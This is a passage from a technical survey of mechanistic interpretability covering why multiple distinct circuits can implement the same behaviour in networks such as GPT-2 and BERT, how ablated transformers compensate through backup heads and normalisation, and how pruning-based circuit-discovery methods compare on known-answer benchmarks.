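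| Pensia and colleagues | *d* log(*dl*/min(*ε*, *δ*)) | Uniform, normal and some others |

There is little room for further improvement, because Pensia and colleagues also proved that pruning a random two-layer network cannot imitate some two-layer networks of width *d* unless the random network's width is at least of order *d* log(1/*ε*).

The same counting explains why solutions are rarely unique. The expected number of subsets that sum to within 0.001 of 0.3 rises from about 0.6 with 10 random numbers to 450 with 20, so a network that is somewhat wider than necessary has many solutions.

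These theorems prove that good masks exist, but Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every kind of data. They also showed that removing whole neurons is much less powerful than removing single weights. Removing neurons from a two-layer random network can do no more than training its last layer alone, which cannot efficiently approximate even one ReLU neuron. Searching over single weights therefore gives much more freedom to construct a behaviour than searching over whole neurons.

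### Three circuits in eight edges

Subset sums also matter in trained networks, because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose eight edges contribute 0.61, 0.39, 0.72, 0.29, 0.48, 0.51, −1.20 and −0.80 to the score for the right answer, for a full-model score of 1.00.

| Edges in the circuit | Score with only these edges | Score with only the other six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 and 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
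| 0.72 and 0.29 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.48 and 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The three pairs have no edges in common, yet each passes both the sufficiency test and the complement test, also called the necessity test. The complement test adds no information here because the contributions add up. The remaining edges' score is the full score minus the circuit's score, which is about zero for any circuit that reproduces the full score. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single circuit either, because all three have two edges. Some larger sets also pass, such as 0.61, 0.72, 0.48 and −0.80, which add up to 1.01.

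Deleting the first pair lowers the score to zero only because the two negative edges cancel the 2.00 that the other two pairs still contribute. The removal looks successful, but if later training halved the negative edges, the score would return to 1.00 without the deleted pair.

### Repeated searches in BERT and in tiny networks

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned the language model BERT five times on each of nine tasks, with different random starting weights in the final, task-specific layer each time. After each run, they removed the attention heads and MLP layers with the lowest gradient scores, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance.

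The surviving heads differed a lot from run to run. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the five runs ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. At any stage, most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the procedure could have removed any of them with about the same effect. But some heads and MLP layers survived all five runs. For most tasks, these held 10 to 26% of the model's weights, and subnetworks made of them alone lost only about 10 points of performance on average.

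Prasanna and colleagues also built subnetworks mainly from the parts that pruning had removed. After retraining, these averaged 0.67 across the tasks, compared with 0.52 for subnetworks of the same size in a BERT with random weights. Most of BERT's parts could therefore be useful for most tasks, although retraining may have given them new roles. The masks may also differ partly because each of the five runs fine-tuned the model again, producing five different models.

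Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by listing every possible circuit in a single trained network. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They could label each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in an average of 535.8 ways that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by connections that have no effect, so the number of distinct mechanisms could be much smaller.

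Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit labellings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the larger searches left out the biggest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. The number fell when a network had to compute several logic functions at once, but only up to four functions. A language model does far more than four things, which might limit how many of its circuits can do the same job, but it also has far more parts.

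### Searching GPT-2 for a second circuit

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for alternative circuits for the same task. They used DiscoGP to train an edge mask for indirect object identification, rewarding the mask for getting the task right, using few edges, and leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. They then repeated the search with a penalty for each edge reused from the first circuit.

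Chen and colleagues found the two circuits described in the first section this way. One has 1,158 edges and the other has 1,289. The two circuits share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. The researchers call this overlap close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. When they deleted either circuit from the full model, the model chose the right name about 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

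The circuits differ more in their wiring than in their components. Each uses about 70% of the model's components, and 64% of the components that appear in at least one circuit appear in both. Much of the difference in wiring also comes from the penalty. The circuits found by two searches that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 18.5%.

Across 20 searches with the penalty, accuracy averaged 99.6% and the circuits averaged 929 edges. Together the circuits used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit. Searches on eight other tasks, in grammar and Python code, produced pairs of accurate circuits that overlapped by between 5.1% and 11.0%.

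ACDC showed the same effect. It tests edges in a fixed order, but the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the heads and kept the same threshold, ACDC's circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared every time. That shared core is much larger than DiscoGP's, but about half of an average circuit still depended on the order of the heads. With zeros as the replacement values, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and shared only 302.

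### A circuit with three edges

With only the 11 shared edges, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested smaller and smaller subsets and found that three of these edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of one attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output.

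This circuit probably reaches the answer differently from the full model. A head's query and key inputs determine which tokens it attends to, and its value input determines what it copies from them. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the query and key inputs, so the head must attend equally to every token. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The repeated name appears twice in the prompt and the other name once, so the head would lower the repeated name's score more. The circuit would then get the right answer from how often each name appears, while the full model relies mostly on its name mover heads.

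Chen and colleagues then deleted the three edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Core edges deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is essential. But the table is strange for a chain, because cutting one link already stops anything that has to pass along the whole chain, so cutting a second should make little further difference. The edges must also matter in some other way. For example, the head's output reaches later layers too.

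At first, the three edges seemed essential as a group, because searches that excluded them found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then split the prompts by whether the repeated name came first or second. For each half, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges. But splitting the prompts also made the task easier. If the repeated name always comes first, the right answer is always the second name, so a circuit could succeed by using position alone. These results are therefore weak evidence that the model has another way of doing the original task.

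### The counting argument for language models

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rival circuits exist. It depends on four premises:

1. **Additivity.** Each edge adds its contribution to the residual stream, and a deleted edge contributes zero. The proof ignores normalisation.
2. **Local linearity.** Each edge's effect on the final scores is nearly the same whichever other edges are present, so a circuit's effect is roughly the sum of its edges' effects.
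3. **Margin.** On every prompt, the full model's top answer leads by at least *γ*, and the circuit's scores differ from the full model's by less than *γ*/2. The top answer then stays the same, because the leader loses less than *γ*/2 and its closest rival gains less than *γ*/2.
4. **Enough circuits.** There are more possible circuits of a given size than distinguishable sets of scores.

The fourth premise implies that at least two circuits must produce nearly the same scores, just as at least two people in a group of 367 must share a birthday. If there are enough circuits, some such pair will also overlap little.

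This argument shows that two circuits agree with each other, but both could be wrong. The theorem assumes in its margin premise that they are close to the full model, which is the main thing it would need to prove. Local linearity is also doubtful when a search deletes 96% of the edges, since attention and MLP layers respond very differently to such altered inputs.

There are about 2 to the power of 6,400 ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges. If each prompt yields one score, rounded to one of 1,000 values, the theorem guarantees that two circuits will have matching scores on up to about 640 prompts. That limit falls to about four prompts if the circuits must also overlap by no more than 4.1%. Low-overlap circuits can exist without this guarantee, and the searches did find them, but the theorem adds little to that evidence.

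### Evidence for stability

Circuits are more consistent across runs when they have to match more of the model's output. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with different seeds and two objectives. When the circuits only had to give the right answer for indirect object identification, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.064. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 0.340. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the whole distribution retains edges unrelated to the task. Another possible reason, based on the counting argument, is that far fewer circuits can match about 50,000 numbers per prompt than can match one.

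The replacement value also matters. Chen and colleagues mostly used zero ablation, which takes the model outside its normal range. They argue that the rival circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. But running a circuit alone with everything else set to zero cannot establish this. The complement test cannot establish it either, because the search favoured circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail, and deleting 1,000 edges could cause that failure through general damage.

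Some of the instability comes from treating varied prompts as one task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of replacing each edge's value in GPT-2 small. For indirect object identification, the same edge's effect varied greatly between prompts, so its average can depend on which prompts are sampled. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matched verbs to singular or plural subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. This suggests that the model has fairly consistent mechanisms for particular kinds of sentence, and that "the task" combines several of them.

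Wu and colleagues also made circuits more consistent between samples by changing the score. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. Their method instead multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step and adds up the results. Across several models and tasks, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. Their method does not help with new wordings, and they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

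Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and guarantee stability. They run a search on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts and keep only the edges it selects almost every time. The resulting circuit stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* prompts:

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

Here *τ* is the fraction of runs that must select an edge, and *p* is the probability of leaving out each prompt. With *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, *r* is 1. Raising *r* to 59 with the same *τ* requires a large dataset, because each run leaves out 99% of the prompts. On indirect object identification, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, while the ordinary search needed 30%.

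The guarantee does not rule out rival circuits. In the eight-edge example, a search that always returned 0.61 and 0.39 would be perfectly stable, but the other two pairs would still exist. The certified circuit is also more than three times as large as either of the two that Chen and colleagues found. The theorem proves only that small changes to the dataset leave the circuit unchanged, which is weaker than Anani and colleagues' claim that their circuits provably reflect the concept rather than artefacts of the dataset.

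*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a stricter guarantee. Its algorithms find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous range of inputs, or while the deleted parts take any value within a range. A test with a wide enough range would reject all three pairs in the eight-edge example, because each works only when the other contributions are zero or cancel out. The method has so far worked on vision models, and Anani and colleagues note that it is limited to small ones because it needs exact verification.

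### "The circuit" and removal

These results make the phrase "the circuit for X" misleading unless the writer also states the prompts, the replacement values, the measure of success and the search method. Even then, "a circuit for X" is usually safer. Chen and colleagues still consider the circuits they found meaningful and causally relevant, but describe each as one of many valid ways to carry out the task. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation need not be unique if the aim is only to predict or control a model.

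Removal is a form of control, and it requires breaking every circuit that can produce the behaviour in the full model. One sufficient circuit is therefore a poor guide to removal, as in the four-neuron example. A single search identifies only one circuit, and repeated searches can reveal others but cannot prove that none remain.

Repeated searches can also identify smaller targets for removal. Deleting a whole circuit from GPT-2 meant cutting more than 1,000 edges, but cutting two of the three core edges lowered accuracy from 100% to about 31%. The removal was still not clean, because accuracy well below 50% means the model now tends to choose the repeated name and so can still tell the two names apart. Chen and colleagues measured only this task, so the cuts may also have damaged other behaviours, and differently worded prompts may still succeed through another circuit.

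## Ablation studies of heads and layers: redundancy and compensation

In 2019, two groups of researchers found that transformers can lose many of their attention heads with little effect on performance. This suggested that the models had spare capacity. Interpretability researchers later found another possible reason, which is that when one part is removed, other parts can change their output and partly compensate. A part can therefore be important in the intact model even if removing it changes almost nothing.

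### Removing heads one at a time and together

Michel and colleagues set the outputs of chosen heads to zero in two trained models, without retraining them. One model translates English into French, and its encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 6 layers of 16 heads each. The other is BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing a single encoder head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for half of those the score went up. Reducing a single layer to its best head had little effect for most layers, but doing this to the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which carries information from the English sentence to the French one, lowered the score by 13.56 points.

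Next they removed heads from the whole model, a tenth at a time, starting with those that had the lowest gradient scores. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% with no noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply.

The single-head results were a poor guide to this drop because many heads were dispensable only as long as others remained. Keeping only 20% of the encoder heads reduced the score to around 30 BLEU. Yet the effects of removing each of the 96 heads individually add up to a gain of about 2.6 points, so if the heads worked independently, removing all of them would improve the translations.

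This redundancy seems to develop during training. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model after each epoch. In early epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, whatever their importance scores. From the tenth epoch, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the BLEU score.

### The heads that survive pruning

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used training to choose which attention heads to keep in an English-to-Russian translation model. They put a hard concrete gate, the kind later used in edge masks, on each of the 48 encoder heads, then continued training the encoder with a penalty for every open gate. They froze the decoder, which produces the translation, so that it could not compensate for the pruned heads.

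On a standard translation dataset, 10 of the 48 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU points of the full model. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25.

Before pruning, Voita and colleagues identified heads with recognisable roles. Positional heads attended most strongly to a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked related words, such as a verb and its object. The best head for that relation picked out the object 78% of the time, compared with 41% when always choosing the most common relative position. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. After pruning removed about two thirds of the heads, the remaining heads still covered all these roles.

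This suggests that the roles matter for translation, but it doesn't show that the same heads had always performed them. As the number of heads fell, some positional heads began to track syntax as well. The encoder was still training, so a surviving head could learn the function of a pruned one.

Continued training probably also explains much of the difference between the two studies. Michel and colleagues' model lost around 6 BLEU points when they removed about 80% of the encoder heads and kept the weights fixed, while Voita and colleagues' model lost 0.15 points at a similar sparsity. The models and languages differ, so the comparison is rough.

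### Deleting whole layers

A transformer can run with an entire layer missing, because the residual stream carries the earlier layers' output to the later ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping one layer changes what every later layer computes. Nearly all the layers mattered for predicting the current token, but layers in the second half of the model depended very little on each other. Deleting one of these later layers therefore removes its own contribution but changes little of what the layers after it compute.

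The damage from removing a layer depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and found that accuracy fell across a wider range of layers on maths questions than on a test of common sense. Removing an early layer lowered maths accuracy by up to 6 percentage points, and removing middle layers also lowered it.

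Tasks that require a long written answer can be even more fragile. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) deleted one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral). Removing a single layer could sharply reduce performance on maths problems or code writing, though the layers whose removal did the most damage differed between models and tasks. Performance on summarising news articles stayed largely stable, and earlier work had found classification tests relatively robust too.

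One likely reason is that errors accumulate in a long solution. Suppose deleting a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%. The chance of getting 100 steps right then falls from about 90% to 37%, but accuracy on a test that needs only one step would barely change. Errors matter less in a summary because many wordings are acceptable. A layer that looks unused on a multiple-choice test may therefore be essential for maths.

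### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across compensation while checking their circuit for indirect object identification. They removed all three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then ranked the remaining heads by their direct influence on the answer and called the top eight backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name.

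Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with backup components. But *The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary, though it may still contribute.

That study compared two ways of measuring a part's importance. The direct effect is what the part's output adds to the answer's score while every other part keeps its original output. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the part and let later parts change their outputs. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation could also disrupt later parts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer.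 Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's score, also reduced it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text. They defined:

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

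If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the ablation. They suggest that self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues could remove single heads so easily.

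### Normalisation, released suppression and true backups

Some self-repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation amplifies everything that is left. If *S* is the size before ablation and *S′* the size after it, Rushing and Nanda show that:

change in score = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect

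Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in size offsets more than a third of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Later studies found much less, which may be partly because they measured the gap between competing answers, while Rushing and Nanda measured the score of a single token. Amplifying a gap of 3 by 2% adds only 0.06. The type of ablation also matters, as zero ablation can cause especially large changes in the size of the residual stream.

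Another form of self-repair comes from components that normally lower the answer's score. If one head adds 1 to the score and a later head subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced this to a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a token's score when earlier layers already predict it and it has appeared in the text. This mechanism accounted for 39% of self-repair in a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that act similarly. A few neurons often accounted for much of the effect, but which ones varied between prompts.

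A true backup adds support for the answer when the usual part is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of this in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers raised the backup heads' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Released suppression cannot explain this increase, because a part that stops opposing the answer can only rise to zero. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when they only removed the name movers.

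Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each mechanism contributes. They removed heads that copy the right name from the prompt and split the result into:

loss at the output = direct contribution removed − suppression released − response of other parts − change from normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest of these heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other parts of the model for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so. The 0.51 is a net figure for all the other heads and MLP layers, so it doesn't measure backup activity alone and could include the effect of MLP neurons that had been suppressing the answer.

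Compensation also changed with model size. Gupta and colleagues estimated the effect of removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution in each of six Pythia models. The 410-million-parameter model made up for the entire loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model's output still fell by about 0.38 logits. The smaller model had more suppression to release, and its other heads responded more. *The Hydra Effect* found plenty of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model on a different task, so large models don't generally lack it, but a head that seems safe to remove from a small model may not be safe to remove from a larger one.

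### A dispute over true backups

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup is opposition that was already present. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied this signal in steps instead of deleting it, from its normal value (*λ* = 1) through neutral (*λ* = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (*λ* = −1).

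If a later part switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the 81 later neurons and other small units they tested, the contribution instead followed a straight line:

contribution = *a* + *γλ*

*γ* was negative for 52 of them, so they favoured the original answer more as the signal weakened. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small's name task also followed a line with a negative slope. They conclude that ablation releases an existing response and does not recruit a new one.

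The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but a backup can respond gradually. With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = −0.5, a part contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is neutral, as a backup would. The slope alone therefore can't distinguish a backup from released suppression without knowing whether the part opposed the answer in the intact model. As a group, Gong and colleagues' backup heads did not oppose it, at least in their direct effect.

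### Telling an unused part from a hidden one

For compression, it may not matter why removing a head or layer did no harm, since the smaller model still works. It does matter to someone trying to locate or delete a behaviour, because the removed part may have had no role in the behaviour, or it may have been the main source and had a backup.

When a part acts directly on the output, the tests below can distinguish these cases. "Frozen" means held at its value in the intact model.

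| Why removing the part changed little | Direct effect | Removal with later parts and normalisation frozen | Joint removal with the compensating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part is unused | Near zero | Little change | No compensating part to remove |
| A backup responded | Large | Score falls | Falls by more than the two single effects combined |
| A part stopped suppressing the answer | Large | Score falls | Falls about as much as after removing the first part alone |
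| Normalisation amplified the rest | Large | Score falls | No compensating part to remove |

Researchers can test whether normalisation is the cause by freezing it separately and letting the later parts of the network respond. If the damage then appears, rescaling had hidden it.

Direct effects are much less useful for early layers. *The Hydra Effect* found that ablating these layers had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because later layers use their output. Freezing the later layers would hide this role, so joint ablation is the better test for an early component.

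In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone. Removing many heads can cause general damage, so as a control they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those closest to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backups.

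Knowing which parts to remove together is harder, because GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads. As with the two interchangeable parts described earlier, a score from the intact model may not distinguish an idle backup from a useless head. Gong and colleagues remove a known set of heads and rank the rest by how much their ablation effects grow. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best intact-model score. Freezing normalisation raised the method's figure to 98%, so rescaling did not produce the result. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve further tests, the average rank agreement with measured repair was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

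If removing one component doesn't change a model's performance on easy tasks, that is weak evidence that the component is unnecessary. The evidence is much stronger if the result also holds with normalisation frozen, on demanding tasks, and after removing plausible substitutes. Michel and colleagues found that BERT could lose 40% of its heads together, which is better evidence of spare capacity than any number of single removals, though only for the task they tested.

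## Benchmarks with known answers: pruning methods as circuit finders

Ablating a part of a network can show that it matters, but researchers can check whether a search has found the right parts only if they already know which parts those are. They have tested searches against circuits traced by hand, transformers compiled from known programs, and information planted in chosen weights. Pruning methods did worse than the alternatives in the first of these comparisons but better in most of the later ones.

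### How the circuit finders work

The simplest circuit finder ranks attention heads by Michel and colleagues' gradient score and keeps the top *k*. Conmy and colleagues extended this method to other components and replaced its zero activations with activations from a contrasting prompt.

Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, learns a mask with hard concrete gates. They wanted a subnetwork whose activations still held enough linguistic information for a simple classifier to read. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier and trained a mask over whole components to minimise:

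KL divergence from the full model + *λ* × expected number of components kept

A larger *λ* gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC's backward search from the output resembles the oldest pruning procedure, which removed one part at a time. After replacing an edge's value with the one from the contrasting prompt, ACDC deletes the edge permanently if:

KL divergence without the edge − KL divergence before < *τ*

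The threshold *τ* limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence but not the total increase, so errors can build up. With *τ* = 0.01, a hundred deletions that each add 0.009 raise the divergence by 0.9.

Edge attribution patching avoids these repeated runs by using the slope score from *Skeletonization*. It scores every edge at once and keeps the highest.

Edge Pruning adapts CoFi Pruning, a compression method that learns masks for large and small units together. An ordinary residual stream holds only a running total, so one head's output can't be removed from the input to just one later component. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store every component's output separately, which takes a lot of memory, and compute each later component's input by adding up a selection of those outputs.

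DiscoGP learns masks for single weights and for edges, using straight-through gradients. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, train it to minimise:

−log(probability the circuit gives the full model's answer) + *λ*₁ × completeness loss + *λ*₂ × share of weights and edges kept

The completeness loss is lowest when the model without the circuit gives every possible answer the same probability. After training, DiscoGP deletes anything that no longer connects to the input or the output.

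| Circuit finder | Parts it removes | Pruning method behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Head importance score | Heads and other components | Gradient score for heads |
| Subnetwork probing | Single weights or whole components | Hard concrete gates |
| ACDC | Edges | One-at-a-time removal |
| Edge attribution patching | Edges | Slope score from *Skeletonization* |
| Edge Pruning | Edges | CoFi Pruning |
| DiscoGP | Single weights and edges | Learned weight masks |
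| Node pruning | Layers, heads and neurons | Hard concrete gates |

### Circuits traced by hand

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with the head importance score and subnetwork probing on five tasks. Researchers had already traced circuits by hand for three of them: indirect object identification, the "greater than" task with years, and completing a Python function's documentation. The other two tasks came from compiled programs.

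For each search, they measured the share of the known circuit's edges that it found and the share of all other edges that it included. They plotted the first share against the second as the search became stricter and used the area under the curve as the score. Perfect recovery scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

This score can make a search look more accurate than it is. The hand-made circuit for indirect object identification has 1,041 of the about 32,500 edges in GPT-2 small. If a search returned 1,000 edges and 600 of them were right, it would have found 58% of the circuit and wrongly included only 1.3% of the other edges, even though 40% of the edges it returned would be wrong.

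ACDC had the highest score on indirect object identification, "greater than" and one of the compiled programs. But the results depended heavily on the settings. ACDC did well on the documentation task when it used that task's own measure of success. On indirect object identification, it did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence, and missed the heads that lower the right answer's score. Even with KL divergence, it found those heads only at very small thresholds.

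The scoring also disadvantages methods that remove whole components. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which reuses this set-up, counts every edge between two kept components as part of the circuit. A search that correctly keeps two heads can therefore lose points for an edge between them that it never selected.

Agreement with a circuit that researchers traced by hand mainly shows that a search can reproduce their work. Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-traced circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. The researchers also relied on replacing activations, so ACDC, which automates that procedure, may miss the same things they did.

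Another test used induction, in which a model continues a repeated phrase (for example, completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley"). All three methods matched the model's predictions much better in a trained network than in one with reset weights, so they were detecting something the network had learned. However, the two pruning methods could also improve their match in the reset network, especially when they replaced activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these methods are more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

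### Transformers compiled from programs

Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the true circuit exactly. They have used two such programs, one that reverses a list and one that reports the fraction of items so far that are the letter x.

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced removed values with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from a contrasting input. One likely reason is that both circuits use the position of each item, which is the same in the original and contrasting inputs, so ACDC deletes the edges that carry it. The resulting circuit can be smaller than the true one and still pass the test.

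Edge Pruning also recovered both circuits perfectly, again with zero ablation. But compiled models are an easy test because they have only two or three layers and Tracr keeps their variables in separate directions. They therefore lack the superposition and backup components that make circuits hard to find in real models. Success on them is weak evidence that a method would work on a language model, although failure counts heavily against the method.

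### Edge Pruning on more prompts and a larger model

Earlier studies had often tested circuits on the same prompts they used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues tested on separate prompts and used 30 sentence templates for the indirect object identification task. On this task, Edge Pruning's circuit with 1.2% of GPT-2 small's edges matched the full model as well as ACDC's circuit with 3.2%. On two easier tasks, which had a single template or only "he" and "she" as answers, the methods performed similarly except at high sparsity.

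The next table compares circuits with about 3.4% of the edges. It gives the KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better, and the search time on one H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | Too slow to run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
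| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

By this measure, ACDC's circuits did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching, which might have come closer to Edge Pruning.

They also searched CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One search used prompts with an instruction, and the other used prompts with three solved examples.

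| Edges kept | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit: 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit: 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits: 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model handles both kinds of prompt with largely the same mechanism. The overlap is about 1,700 times what chance would give, but two circuits that evaluate the same kind of expression would be expected to overlap more than chance. A more informative baseline would be the overlap with a circuit for an unrelated task, because some edges may be useful for almost any task.

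The circuits don't copy the model exactly either. The instruction circuit's accuracy was less than 3 percentage points below the model's, but the two gave different answers to 10% of the questions. Since each question has only two possible answers, the circuit must have correctly answered some that the model got wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues caution that even a circuit that matches the model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them.

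### Node pruning

Haider and colleagues returned to removing components, but searched at several scales at once. They put gates on whole attention and MLP layers, attention heads and single neurons. Closing a layer's gate removes everything inside it. For GPT-2 small, the method trains only 55,465 mask values.

On indirect object identification, the search removed half the MLP layers, 76% of the heads and at least 60% of the MLP neurons. The remaining circuit predicted the right name 95.8% of the time. On the "greater than" task, 9 of the model's 144 heads were enough for 99.2% accuracy. Edge Pruning and edge attribution patching removed no MLP layers on any of the three tasks.

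That comparison favours node pruning because Haider and colleagues counted a component as removed by an edge method only if it had become disconnected, which edge methods are not designed to do. Node pruning also matched the model's full predictions less closely than Edge Pruning did, with a KL divergence of 0.466 compared with 0.169 on indirect object identification.

The method scales well. For indirect object identification, it removed 91% of the attention heads but only 28% of the MLP layers in Llama-3.1-8B, using a single 40 GB GPU. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, runs with five random seeds produced very similar circuits, and some of the surviving heads had roles like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. But the method doesn't show which of the surviving components exchange information.

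### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Yu and colleagues tested circuits more strictly by setting everything outside them to zero. These are their results for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Weights kept | Edges kept | Accuracy of the circuit | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask value per component | 71.05% | 100% | 99.2% | 57.8% |
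| Subnetwork probing | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
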